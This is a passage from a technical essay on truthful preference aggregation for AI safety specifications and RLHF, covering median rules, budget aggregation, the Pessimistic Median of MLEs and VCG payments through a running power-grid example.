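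In the worst case, these lotteries lose a considerable share of the maximum welfare. For three policies, many stakeholders and rescaled utilities, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen show that the best truthful lottery based on rankings guarantees between 61.6% and 64.1% of that maximum. Some truthful lotteries that also use numerical utilities guarantee more than 66%, but none can guarantee 94%. Nobody has yet described all the truthful lotteries that use numerical utilities, and Wojtowicz and colleagues list this as an open problem.

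A random dictatorship would also be hard to defend to the public. A regulator would have to explain why a draw had given the operator sole control over the hospital's power supply.

### The cost in learning from human feedback

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) use the theorem to calculate how much welfare a strategyproof training method must give up. In their model, $k$ labelers provide the feedback, each with a private reward function, and social welfare is the labelers' average reward.

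Their Theorem 3.5 states that with $k$ labelers, any strategyproof algorithm falls short of the best possible welfare by at least $(k-1)/k$ in the worst case. By Corollary 3.6, it cannot guarantee more than $1/k$ of that welfare. With three labelers, it would lose at least two thirds in the worst case, however much data it had.

The proof turns a voting problem into a training problem:

1. Each option in the vote becomes an action that the AI system can take in a single situation. Every action has its own feature, so a labeler can value the actions in any order.
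2. Each labeler's rewards follow their ranking. The first choice is worth 1, the second almost 1, and the others almost nothing.
3. The voting rule selects whichever action the algorithm selects. If no labeler can gain by lying to the algorithm, no voter can gain by lying to the voting rule.

Suppose the algorithm always lost less than $(k-1)/k$. Then the voting rule could not be a dictatorship, because the dictator's favourite action might be everyone else's last choice, while the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The dictator's favourite would then have a total reward of 1, and the second choice would have a total of almost $k$. The rule also could not be limited to two actions, because all the labelers might consider both almost worthless. The rule would therefore be strategyproof, have no dictator, and allow at least three actions to win, which Gibbard and Satterthwaite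 proved impossible.

This is a worst case, and the welfare loss in the grid example is much smaller. Letting the operator or the hospital decide gives a welfare of 11 out of a possible 15, or 73%, while letting the residents decide gives the full 15. The proof also needs a situation with several mutually exclusive actions, so it doesn't conflict with Wojtowicz and colleagues' separate votes, which are each between two actions.

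### Do the bounds cover randomised policies?

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend their proof to AI policies that choose actions at random. They treat every strategyproof lottery rule as a mixture of dictatorships and duple rules, but Gibbard's theorem allows the mixture to include any truthful unilateral rule, not just dictatorships, so the proof has a gap.

In the test cases, each labeler has a different favourite, but all share a second choice worth almost as much to them. A dictatorship never selects this shared second choice, and a duple rule seldom includes it among its two options. A rule that picks a labeler at random, then tosses a coin between that labeler's top two choices, selects it half the time. With three labelers, this truthful rule achieves about two thirds of the best possible welfare in every test case, twice the supposed maximum.

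The $1/k$ ratio still holds, but by a different argument. *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (Fotakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2015) proves that no truthful lottery over $m$ options can guarantee more than $1/m$ of the maximum welfare if nobody rescales the utilities. The same idea works for $k$ labelers. Suppose each labeler places a small value on a different action and no value on any other. The algorithm must select at least one of these $k$ actions with probability at most $1/k$. Now suppose that action becomes a thousand times more valuable to its labeler. Its probability can't change, because the labeler wants it to be as high as possible in both cases. If the two reports led to different probabilities, the labeler would always submit the one that gave the higher probability. Almost all the available welfare now depends on an action that the algorithm selects with probability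 at most $1/k$.

This argument doesn't prove the full loss in Theorem 3.5, which is an absolute amount. With three labelers and rewards of at most 1, it proves an average loss of about 2/9, not 2/3, because only one labeler has much to lose. A construction by Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen suggests a partial repair, in which each labeler has many favourites that nobody else values, all slightly better than a shared compromise. If a labeler has nine such favourites, a truthful rule that consults only that labeler and treats all options alike can select the compromise at most a tenth of the time. This should give the larger loss for lotteries based on rankings, but that loss remains unproven for lotteries that combine several labelers' numerical reports.

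### How much the theorem proves

The theorem guarantees that somebody can gain by lying under at least one combination of preferences. Three stakeholders can rank three policies in 216 combinations, and a rule is manipulable if somebody can gain by lying in just one of them. The theorem does not cover how often such combinations arise in practice or how hard they are to recognise.

The theorem also can't measure how much a lie benefits the liar or changes social welfare, because it uses only rankings. In the Borda example, the hospital gained 3 by lying. If C were worth 8.99 to the hospital instead of 6, its ranking would be the same, but it would gain only 0.01. If B were worth 30 to the hospital, the same lie would raise social welfare from 15 to 32.

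Worst-case losses can be equally misleading. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare. But when they tested it on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, AI answers and self-driving cars, it lost only a limited share. The worst case occurs when a small group has very strong preferences and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. Their data generally didn't have this structure, but a safety specification easily could. For example, a hospital may depend on a large reserve, while thousands of other customers would each save a little money without it.

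Giving up strategyproofness can do just as much harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one strategic labeler can destroy almost all the welfare under an existing training method. In their example, the action that is marginally better for the labeler is also the only one with a feature that nobody values, so the labeler claims to care intensely about that feature. The hospital could similarly insist on a useless piece of equipment that only policy B includes.

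The theorem still allows rules that are only Bayesian incentive compatible or approximately strategyproof. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) treats full strategyproofness as too restrictive and instead limits how much a group can gain by misreporting in equilibrium. In its model, each group cares only about the probability of its top choice. A hospital that would accept C as a compromise also cares about the probability of C, so the same limit might not hold for it.

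## Truthful procedures without payments

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that stakeholders might rank the outcomes in any order. When their preferences have more structure, some rules make honest reporting a best strategy without using payments or giving anyone complete control. Each of these rules has drawbacks. Most ignore how strongly people feel, and several stop working when requirements interact.

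### A single risk limit

Suppose the specification needs one number, the highest acceptable yearly chance that the hospital loses power for more than a minute. A stricter limit costs everyone more, so each stakeholder has an ideal limit. The operator's is 1 in 1,000, the residents' is 1 in 100,000 and the hospital's is 1 in 1,000,000. If preferences are single-peaked, meaning each stakeholder likes a limit less the further it is from their ideal, the authority can adopt the median ideal, 1 in 100,000.

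The hospital can't improve this result by exaggerating. Its honest report is on the strict side of the median, so a stricter one would leave the median unchanged. A report on the lax side would make the limit laxer, which the hospital doesn't want. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the operator, whose honest report is on the lax side. The residents already have the limit they want.

The mean gives no such protection. The table shows what happens if the hospital claims to need a limit of 1 in 10 billion.

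| Rule | Honest reports | Hospital exaggerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mean of the probabilities | about 1 in 3,000 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| Mean on a logarithmic scale | about 1 in 46,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

On the logarithmic scale, which counts factors of ten, the hospital gets exactly the limit it wants. On the ordinary scale it can barely change the mean, but the operator can get its ideal of 1 in 1,000 by claiming about 1 in 335. The choice of scale therefore determines who can shift the mean by misreporting. Dietrich and List (2026) point out in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that averaging makes sense only when the scale isn't arbitrary, while the median only requires values that can be ranked from low to high.

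The three grid policies also fit this pattern if the authority orders them by reserve size, as A, C, B. The operator's favourite is at one end, the hospital's is at the other, and the residents' favourite, C, is the median. C also has the highest social welfare, but the median rule doesn't guarantee that. Its main drawback is that the outcome doesn't depend on how strong each party's preferences are. If B were worth 30 to the hospital, the median would still be C, although B would then be worth 32 in total and C only 15.

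### Phantoms, quantiles and coalitions

The median belongs to a larger family of rules, the generalised medians, which add fixed reports called phantoms to the real ones and take the median of them all. Moulin studied these rules in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980), for voters who have single-peaked preferences and report only their favourite point. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) restates Moulin's result for a quantity between 0 and 1. With $n$ voters, the truthful rules that are continuous and treat all voters alike are exactly the medians of the $n$ reports and $n+1$ phantoms. To avoid outcomes that everyone would like to change in the same direction, the rule must place one phantom at 0 and another at 1. These two cancel out, leaving $n-1$ phantoms.

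An authority can use phantoms to build caution into the rule before anybody reports. With three stakeholders and two phantoms at the strictest possible limit, the median of the five numbers is the strictest real request. The rule "adopt whatever the most cautious stakeholder asks for" is therefore truthful. This is surprising, because stakeholders can easily exaggerate a minimum standard, but here the hospital has to live with the exact limit it names, and by assumption a limit stricter than its ideal is worse for it. If others paid the whole cost of a stricter limit, the hospital's ideal might be zero risk, and it could honestly ask for that. The rule would still be truthful, but the specification might be unaffordable.

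With many stakeholders, a less extreme option is a quantile rule, which takes the report at a fixed position in the order. An authority could choose the limit that only about a fifth of stakeholders consider too lax. Dietrich and List show that such rules, like the median, are immune to manipulation.

Spreading the phantoms evenly between 0 and 1 gives a compromise between the median and the mean. Suppose the operator asks for a reserve of 0, the residents for 0.2 and the hospital for 1. The median is 0.2 and the mean is 0.4. With phantoms at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the result is 1/3. According to Freeman and colleagues, Caragiannis and others proved that this placement stays closer to the mean in the worst case than any other.

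Under a generalised median, a coalition can't make all its members better off by misreporting together. It can raise the result only if a member who wanted at most the current level reports a higher one, and that member ends up worse off. The others could still compensate this member, perhaps with a favour in another negotiation. The plain median also depends heavily on who counts as a stakeholder. If two of the hospital's suppliers joined and repeated its demand, three of the five reports would ask for 1 in 1,000,000, and that would become the limit.

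### A list of requirements

Many specifications contain yes-or-no requirements, such as an emergency shutdown or a monthly generator test. Under voting by committees, each stakeholder lists the requirements they want. For each requirement, the rule specifies in advance which groups of stakeholders are large or important enough to include it. These are the winning groups, and any group that contains one also wins. The specification includes a requirement if the stakeholders who listed it form a winning group. In the simplest version, voting by quota, a requirement needs a fixed number of supporters, which can differ between requirements.

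This flexibility is useful for safety. An emergency shutdown could have a quota of one, so that any stakeholder can insist on it, while a cost-saving exemption might need everyone's support. A rule about the hospital's own power line could require the hospital's agreement.

Honesty is a stakeholder's best strategy when each requirement gets a separate yes-or-no vote and preferences are separable. Preferences are separable if whether a stakeholder wants a requirement never depends on what else is in the specification. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou proved in 1991 which rules are truthful for such preferences. As *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) states their theorem, if every list of requirements must be able to win, the truthful rules are exactly those that use voting by committees. If the rules must also treat voters equally, they are exactly those that use voting by quota.

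*Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) examines preferences that are not separable, because truth-telling is then no longer always best. For example, an authority might be deciding whether to require a remote shutdown switch and a monitoring station to supervise it. The hospital values having both at 9, having neither at 3, and having the switch alone at 0, because it considers an unsupervised switch dangerous. The operator lists only the switch, the residents list nothing, and each requirement needs two supporters. If the hospital honestly lists both, the specification includes the switch but not the station. If the hospital lists nothing, the specification includes neither, so the hospital gains 3 and the authority never learns that the hospital wanted both.

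Vote-trading is a problem even when preferences are separable. Suppose the hospital wants a second power line and the residents want a noise limit on generators. Each proposal benefits its supporter by 5, harms the other party by 1 and harms the operator by 10. Under majority rule, both proposals fail if everyone votes honestly. If the hospital and the residents agree to vote for both, each gains 4 and the operator loses 20. A secret vote would discourage this deal, because each party does better by breaking its promise whatever the other does. Open negotiations between organisations that meet every year make such promises easier to enforce.

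### Requirements that cannot all hold

Separate votes can also reward misreporting when the verifier can certify either of two cost savings but not both. Suppose each stakeholder may therefore list at most one, and the authority adopts a saving only if everyone lists it, which guarantees a certifiable result. The hospital and the residents prefer the second saving. The operator prefers the first, but would rather have the second than neither. If all three are honest, neither saving passes. The operator can get the second one adopted by listing it instead of the first, so it gains by lying, even though the lie also makes the others better off.

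Numerical targets have the same problem when one depends on the others. In the next table, stakeholders state targets for the yearly number of outages, their average length and the total hours without power.

| | Outages | Average hours | Total hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Hospital | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Residents | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Median** | **3** | **2** | **3** |

Each stakeholder's targets are consistent, but the medians are not, because three outages of two hours total six hours. The authority could ignore the third column and multiply the first two medians. But then residents who care mainly about the total could claim to want only 1.5 outages. The median number of outages would fall to 1.5, and the total from six hours to the three they want.

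Dietrich and List prove that this difficulty is general. Their theorem applies when constraints link three or more issues in a way that doesn't reduce to conflicts between pairs of issues. No rule that resists manipulation can then meet all four of these conditions: accept every consistent set of reports, always produce a consistent result, treat stakeholders equally, and treat any two opposing positions alike when they divide the group. The last condition is probably the easiest for a safety authority to give up, since it may want to favour the stricter position anyway. However, the theorem doesn't show that giving it up would let a rule resist manipulation and meet the other three.

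The length of the list may also be limited. If engineers can implement only ten requirements, the authority could choose the ten with the most approvals. This is truthful if stakeholders care only about how many of their approved requirements make the list, but it lets a narrow majority fill all ten places. *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (2021) proves that, for rules based on approvals, even very weak guarantees of proportional representation conflict with very weak forms of truthfulness. Such a rule therefore cannot be truthful and also protect a share of the list for a hospital in the minority.

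### Shares of a fixed budget

Stakeholders may also have to divide a fixed safety budget. In Freeman and colleagues' model, each voter reports an ideal division, and the harm to a voter from any other division is the sum of the absolute differences between its shares and the ideal ones. The table shows three reports and the results under different rules.

| | Reserve | Repair crews | Monitoring |
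| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Hospital | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Residents | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Mean | 47% | 33% | 20% |
| Median of each column | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Independent markets | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The hospital can move the mean closer to its ideal by falsely asking for 100% reserve, which reduces the total distance from about 87 percentage points to 80. This kind of lie doesn't work on the separate medians, but they add up to 110%.

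Freeman and colleagues solve this with moving phantoms. Under their independent markets rule, four phantoms start at zero. The lowest stays there while the other three rise, keeping all four evenly spaced. In each column, the rule takes the median of the three reports and the four phantoms. The phantoms stop when these medians add up to 100%, in this case at 0%, 20%, 40% and 60%.

A lie can change where the phantoms stop, but it cannot bring the overall result closer to the liar's ideal. The proof separates the lie's effect into two steps. In the first, the phantoms stay where they were, and any change in a column's median moves it away from the liar's ideal, as with an ordinary median. In the second, the phantoms move again, which may bring the result closer, but by no more than the total distance lost in the first step.

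A different choice of moving phantoms minimises the total distance between the chosen budget and the voters' ideal budgets. It is also truthful, but it favours majorities. If 100 voters want to spend everything on reserve and 99 want to spend everything on repairs, it gives the whole budget to reserve. The independent markets mechanism gives reserve 100/199 and repairs 99/199.

This proportionality sacrifices some efficiency. In the table, moving ten percentage points from monitoring to repair crews would bring the operator closer to its ideal and leave the other two as far from theirs as before. Freeman and colleagues prove that every proportional rule in their family sometimes misses improvements that hurt nobody. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (De Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) presents truthful rules outside the family and proves that the known limits on fairness apply to them too.

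The assumption about preferences is also restrictive because it treats a missing percentage point as equally bad for every budget item. The residents could ask to spend everything on monitoring, and independent markets would then divide the budget into 50%, 25% and 25%. Monitoring would gain 5 points, while the other two shares would move a total of 25 points further from the residents' ideal. The lie would benefit the residents if they cared more than five times as much about monitoring as about the other items. A stakeholder who depends on one safeguard could easily have such preferences.

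### Choosing a stakeholder by lot

Random dictatorship, which adopts the favourite of a randomly drawn stakeholder, needs none of these assumptions about preferences. But when it sets a single limit, it may choose an extreme one. In the example above, it has a one-third chance of adopting the operator's limit of 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times laxer than the median. If the grid always ran at its limit, the overall chance of an outage would be about 1 in 3,000, the same as under the mean of the probabilities, which is easily manipulated.

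Drawing lots is more reasonable for an AI system that makes thousands of small decisions, because good and bad luck then largely even out. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, if utilities are linear in a fixed set of features, the developer can replace the draw for each decision with a single model that gives everyone the same expected utility, exactly or to any desired accuracy. The developer has to fix each person's chance of selection before seeing the reports. A specification for a grid, however, may stay in force for years, so the stakeholders live with the result of one draw.

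Coalitions can gain by naming a compromise. If C were worth 6 to the operator instead of 4, the draw would give the operator 5.3 on average and the hospital 5. If both named C, they would make C certain and get 6 each. The residents would gain too, so this manipulation would be welcome, but it requires trust because the operator would do better still by secretly naming A.

### Why learning from comparisons rewards misreports

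Standard training on comparisons between pairs of answers behaves like a Borda count, so people can help a favourite answer by ranking its main rival too low. According to An and Du, Siththaranjan and colleagues showed the link to the Borda count in 2023. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* adds that a system trained to maximise the learned reward, with nothing to keep it close to its earlier behaviour, always gives the answer with the highest Borda score.

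Whether labelers can gain by misreporting depends partly on how the developer uses the learned reward. Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse a system that answers at random, in proportions that match the labelers' choices as closely as the model allows. If each labeler always chooses the answer they prefer, and the training questions resemble those the system will face later, this procedure becomes a set of separate votes in which no labeler gains by misreporting. Labelers who sometimes waver can still gain by exaggerating. Someone who slightly prefers an answer, and would honestly pick it 60% of the time, would have more influence by picking it every time.

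Some newer methods estimate each labeler's reward function separately and then maximise the total. This makes intensity count, which gives a single liar more power. One such method, called Pessimistic Social Welfare, is the one that a single strategic labeler can ruin in Proposition 3.4 of Kleine Buening and colleagues. Here is a version of their example with eleven labelers and two possible actions:

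| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action *a* | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |
| Action *b* | 0 | 0.100 | 0.995 |

Ten labelers value only feature 1, each with a weight of 0.1. The eleventh values only feature 2, with a weight of 1. Nobody values feature 3. If all the labelers report honestly, action *a* has a total value of 0.99 and *b* has 0.1, so the method selects *a*.

The model limits each labeler's weight vector to a length of 1. The eleventh labeler now claims to put a weight of 1 on feature 3 and none on the others. Action *b* then appears to be worth 0.995, slightly more than *a*, so the method selects it. The eleventh labeler gains 0.1 by lying, and the other ten lose all the value they would have received from *a*.

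This lie fails if the procedure takes the median weight on each feature. Ten of the eleven labelers report zero weight on feature 3, so its median weight is zero. The median weight on feature 1 is 0.1, and *a* wins.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues build this idea into a training method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's observed answers most probable. The method has five steps:

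1. The developer gives each labeler a predetermined set of $n$ comparisons, so labelers control only their answers.
2. From these answers, the developer computes an MLE of each labeler's weights on $d$ known features.
3. The developer draws a confidence region around each MLE, which shrinks as $n$ grows and contains the weights behind the answers with high probability.
4. For every combination of weights within these regions, the developer takes the median weight on each feature. This produces a set of possible median weights.
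5. The developer scores each policy by its value under the least favourable weights in this set, and selects the policy with the best score.

The last step makes the method pessimistic. If there is one feature and its median weight might be positive or negative, any departure from zero could do harm, so the method leaves the feature at zero.

The guarantees depend on two main assumptions. Each labeler's reward must be a weighted sum of the known features, and the system must be able to set the average level of each feature independently, so that the possible combinations form a box. The method then sets a feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative, which is in effect a majority vote on each feature. If the method had everyone's exact reported weights, honesty would always be the best strategy. The box assumption also excludes the mutually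 exclusive actions behind Kleine Buening and colleagues' lower bound of $(k-1)/k$ on the welfare loss.

A power grid can't meet the box assumption if more reserve always means less saving. Suppose one policy offers only savings and the other only reserve. The operator's weights are 2 on savings and 1 on reserve, the hospital's are 1 and 3, and the residents' are 3 and 2.5. The median weight is 2 on savings and 2.5 on reserve, so the reserve policy is chosen. If the operator claims a weight of 3 on savings, the median weight on savings rises to 3 and the savings policy is chosen instead. Measured by the true weights, the operator gains 1, but the total value to all three falls from 6.5 to 6.

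### The incentive bound

Even in a box, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer must estimate the weights from a limited number of answers. A labeler who slightly likes a feature may give answers that make the weight look negative. Pretending to like it strongly would make that mistake less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, labeler $i$ can gain at most

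$$c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of labelers and $c$ is a constant. The coverage coefficient $\kappa_i$ is large when labeler $i$'s comparisons reveal little about some of the possible policies. This bound requires good data about every policy, because a lie might lead to any of them, whereas bounds on a system's performance usually require good data only about the best policy. The labeler can't increase $\kappa_i$, since it depends only on the questions.

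Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. However, the proof doesn't give a value for $c$, so an authority can't use the formula to calculate how many comparisons would keep the possible gain below a chosen limit. $c$ also grows roughly exponentially with the largest reward the model allows, because people with very strong preferences answer almost every comparison the same way, which reveals little about how strong their preferences are.

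The bound holds whatever the other labelers report, but it covers only one labeler changing their answers. Vote-trading would undermine this procedure as it does voting by committees, except that labelers would trade over features instead of requirements.

### The welfare bound and a missing assumption

Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound how far the selected policy falls short of the best average welfare when everyone is honest:

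$$c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; c\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The coefficient $\kappa^*$ measures how well the data cover the best policy, based on the labeler whose data cover it worst. The first term is the loss from using medians instead of means, and it shrinks as the number of labelers grows. The second comes from estimation errors and grows with the number of labelers unless each answers more comparisons. Keeping it roughly constant when the number of labelers doubles requires four times as many comparisons from each labeler, or eight times as many in total. The same bound holds if labelers use any strategy that is always at least as good as the alternatives. Similar results hold for systems that act over many steps, such as grid controllers.

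The first term needs an assumption that the paper leaves out. The proof treats the median of many randomly drawn weights as close to their mean, but this can fail when the distribution is skewed. Suppose reserve size is the only feature, on a scale from −1 to 1. Sixty percent of labelers give it a weight of −0.1 because a smaller reserve would save them a little money. The other 40% depend on the reserve and give it a weight of 0.9. The median weight is −0.1, so the method chooses the smallest reserve and average welfare is −0.3. The mean weight is 0.3, so the largest reserve would have given an average of 0.3. Adding labelers or comparisons would not close this gap of 0.6.

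The method therefore approaches the best policy only if the median and the mean have the same direction for each feature, as they usually do when opinions are spread evenly around the mean. This is a serious limitation because opinions about safety requirements are often lopsided. The bound is also of little use to three organisations negotiating one specification, because its first term is small only when there are many labelers. The incentive bound still applies to them if the system can adjust each feature independently.

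### Limiting what a group can gain

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes a training method that meets two conditions. Population-proportional alignment requires each option's probability to be at least a certain fraction of the share of people who rank it first. Population-bounded manipulability sets a cap, based on a group's size, on the probability that the group can secure for its shared favourite by misreporting. Random dictatorship meets both conditions perfectly, but it needs to know how many people rank each option first. This can't be determined from pairwise comparisons, because two populations with different favourites can produce identical comparison results.

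The comparisons do give an upper limit. Let $u_i$ be the share of people who prefer option $i$ to its strongest rival. Everyone whose favourite is $i$ belongs to this share, so the group can't be larger than $u_i$. The method selects each option with a probability proportional to this limit:

$$\pi_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

In the grid example, one of the three stakeholders prefers A to its strongest rival, one prefers B to C, and two prefer C to each of the others. The limits are 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, so A and B each win with 25% probability and C wins with 50%. Expected social welfare is 13, compared with 15 if C is always selected.

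Now let $w_i$ be the true share of people whose favourite is $i$. If that whole group misreports together, the probability of its favourite can rise to at most

$$\frac{u_i}{u_i+1-w_i} \;\le\; \frac{1+w_i}{2}.$$

For the hospital, $u_i$ and $w_i$ are both 1/3, so the tighter limit is 1/3. The hospital can reach it by reporting the ranking B, A, C, which makes all three policies equally likely. But this also raises the probability of A, and the hospital's expected value falls from 5.25 to 5. The lie would benefit the hospital only if C were worth less than 4.5 to it. Unlike the bound for the Pessimistic Median, this one applies to coordinated lies, provided that everyone involved has the same favourite. It doesn't apply to an alliance between the operator and the hospital.

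In an experiment with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, a single group's manipulation raised the probability of its favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under standard training. The average was about 0.09 points under a version of the new method that leans slightly towards popular options. However, the basic version of the new method won only 60% of comparisons against a randomly chosen film, while standard training won 78%.

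Making the method favour popular options more strongly improves its results but also brings back the incentive to lie. In the extreme version, the option with the highest $u_i$ always wins. In the grid example, C is then certain to win if everyone reports honestly. But if the hospital falsely reports the ranking B, A, C, it creates the same three-way tie as under the Borda count, so B can win.

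## Paying for influence on the specification

An authority that charges nothing for influence can't tell whether the operator in the grid example is telling the truth when it claims that policy A is worth 20 to it. The authority can instead charge the operator, if A is chosen, an amount equal to the loss A causes everyone else. The operator will then want A only when A is worth at least that much to it.

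### Charging each stakeholder for its effect on the others

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists, turns this idea into a general rule. Clarke's pivotal mechanism for public projects is one version of it. Stakeholders report a value for each policy, and the authority selects the policy with the highest total. Each stakeholder then pays the loss that its report causes the others. Write $x$ for the selected policy and $r_j(y)$ for the value that stakeholder $j$ reports for policy $y$. Stakeholder $i$ pays

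$$p_i \;=\; \max_{y}\sum_{j\ne i} r_j(y)\;-\;\sum_{j\ne i} r_j(x).$$

The first term is the most the others could have had if $i$ had not taken part. The second is what they get under the selected policy.

With honest reports, C wins with a total value of 15. The operator and the residents together value A at 11 and C at 9, so without the hospital they would have chosen A, and the hospital pays the difference of 2. The other two pay nothing. After payments, the operator has a net value of 4, the hospital 4 and the residents 5.

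Now suppose the operator claims 15 for A. A wins with a total of 16, and the hospital and the residents get 1 between them. They could have had 11, so the operator pays the difference of 10. Its net gain is 0, but it would have gained 4 by telling the truth.

Each stakeholder in effect chooses from a price list that only the others' reports can change. With honest reports, the prices are:

| | A | B | C |
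| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Residents | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three stakeholders like C best after subtracting these prices from their true values. If A were really worth 20 to the operator, the operator would pay 10 and keep 10, which is more than the 4 it gets from C. The authority would then correctly select A.

The proof that honesty is always best takes only a few lines. If stakeholder $i$'s true values are $v_i$, its value minus its payment is

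$$\Big[v_i(x)+\sum_{j\ne i} r_j(x)\Big]\;-\;\max_{y}\sum_{j\ne i} r_j(y).$$

$i$'s report cannot change the last term, so $i$ wants the policy that maximises the bracket. The authority selects the policy that maximises the same sum with $r_i$ in place of $v_i$. If $i$ reports honestly, the two sums are identical and the authority picks the policy that $i$ would pick. This holds even if the others lie. Laboratory subjects often misreport under the pivotal mechanism even though they gain nothing by it.

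The authority can replace the last term with any amount that depends only on the others' reports. Csóka (2026), in *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism*, notes that if stakeholders may have any values and the authority always selects the best policy, only payments of this form make honesty a dominant strategy. An authority that wants both properties must therefore use some version of VCG.

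### Prices computed in a world model

The grid table treats the value of each policy as known. In practice, stakeholders might instead report how much they value particular events, such as an hour without power or a tonne of fuel saved, and the world model would predict how often these events happen under each policy. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimism meets VCG*, define a VCG price for this setting. Their value function $V^{\pi}(R)$ is the total reward $R$ that policy $\pi$ is expected to produce from a fixed starting point. If $R_{-i}$ is the sum of the rewards that everyone except $i$ reports, and $\pi$ is the selected policy, stakeholder $i$ pays

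$$p_i \;=\; \max_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}(R_{-i})\;-\;V^{\pi}(R_{-i}).$$

To find the hospital's price, the authority computes the best policy for the grid ignoring the hospital's needs, then compares how the others do under that policy and under the selected one. If the model is exact, the earlier proof applies unchanged.

An inexact model can make lying worthwhile. Suppose A is really worth 15 to the operator, but the model underestimates the fuel that A saves and computes a value of 10 from the operator's honest report. C wins, and the operator nets 4. If the operator overstates how much it cares about fuel, it can push the computed value above 14, win A at a price of 10 and net 5. Here the lie corrects the model's mistake, because A is really worth 16 in total and C is worth 15. But an operator that was wrong about its own savings would be just as tempted to lie when the model was right.

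It follows from the proof that if the model misjudges a stakeholder's own value for each policy by at most ε, that stakeholder can gain at most 2ε by lying. Lyu and colleagues show that when a designer learns from $K$ recorded runs of the system, the possible gain falls in proportion to $K^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many records. The records must also cover the relevant policies well. A grid that has always run cautiously would provide few records about A.

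Errors in the first term of the price are less harmful to honesty, because the stakeholder's report doesn't enter that term, but they do change how much the stakeholder pays. Lyu and colleagues let the designer choose whether to err high or low, and suggest that when the decision concerns public goods, the designer should bear the cost of this uncertainty rather than the participants.

Learning the prices while the system is running is harder still. Lyu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments*, point out that nobody runs the policy that ignores one participant, so ordinary operation produces little data about it. Their algorithm therefore starts with an exploration phase. Over $T$ rounds, its total shortfall compared with the ideal mechanism grows like $T^{2/3}$, whereas $\sqrt{T}$ is usual when a system only has to learn a good policy. They prove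 that no algorithm can improve on the $T^{2/3}$ rate. On a power grid, exploring would mean trying policies that disregard the hospital, which is just what a safety specification should prevent. An authority would have to explore in a simulator instead, and any errors in the simulator could make the prices wrong.

The guarantee also weakens if stakeholders can revise their reports as events unfold. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, propose using VCG to charge AI agents for the harm their actions do to others. Their agents submit new values at every step, so honesty is each agent's best strategy only if the others are honest too. It can also be unclear what counts as an honest value, as in their example of a treasure worth 100 to one agent and 90 to another. If the first agent reports 10, its expected profit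 after paying for the treasure, and the second reports the full 90, the second gets the treasure despite valuing it less. A specification process would need rules on whether the values stakeholders report should already account for future payments.

### Groups that share a language model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply VCG to the training of AI systems. They imagine a company that trains one language model for several paying groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its number of members $w_i$ and a reward model that scores possible answers. The company picks the trained model θ that maximises

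$$\sum_i w_i v_i(\theta)\;-\;D(\theta),$$

where $v_i(\theta)$ is the average score that group $i$ gives the model's answers, and $D(\theta)$ is a penalty for straying from the original model.

Sun and colleagues prove that, without payments, almost every group can gain by misreporting. A group that sees some value in every answer can gain just by understating the value of the answer it likes least. The one clear exception is groups that are indifferent between all answers.

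The payment is the VCG payment, with the penalty treated as an extra participant that cannot misreport. Each group pays the amount by which its participation lowers the other groups' total value, net of the penalty. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, and an honest group's value minus its payment is never below zero. With the usual penalties, any other truthful payment rule can differ from this one only by an amount that the group's own report doesn't affect. The method requires an objective that sums the groups' values, so it doesn't work for one that multiplies them, as Nash's rule does, or one that counts only the worst-off group.

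The experiments use Meta's Llama-2 7B language model. In one task, the model is a chat assistant, and one group wants harmless answers while the other wants funny ones. In the other task, it summarises Reddit posts, and one group cares about the summary's quality while the other cares about its faithfulness to the post. To save computation, Sun and colleagues trained a model for each reward and blended these into a small set of candidates. They then simulated a group lying by overstating its membership or by exaggerating how far its preferences differ from the other group's. Both lies got the group a model it preferred, but its payment rose by more than it gained.

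The next table comes from an additional simulation with three groups, based on another team's published results. The first group values helpfulness and actually has four members.

| Members claimed | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value to the group | 1.05 | 3.54 | 4.00 |
| Payment | 0.62 | 5.37 | 6.51 |
| Value minus payment | 0.43 | −1.83 | −2.51 |
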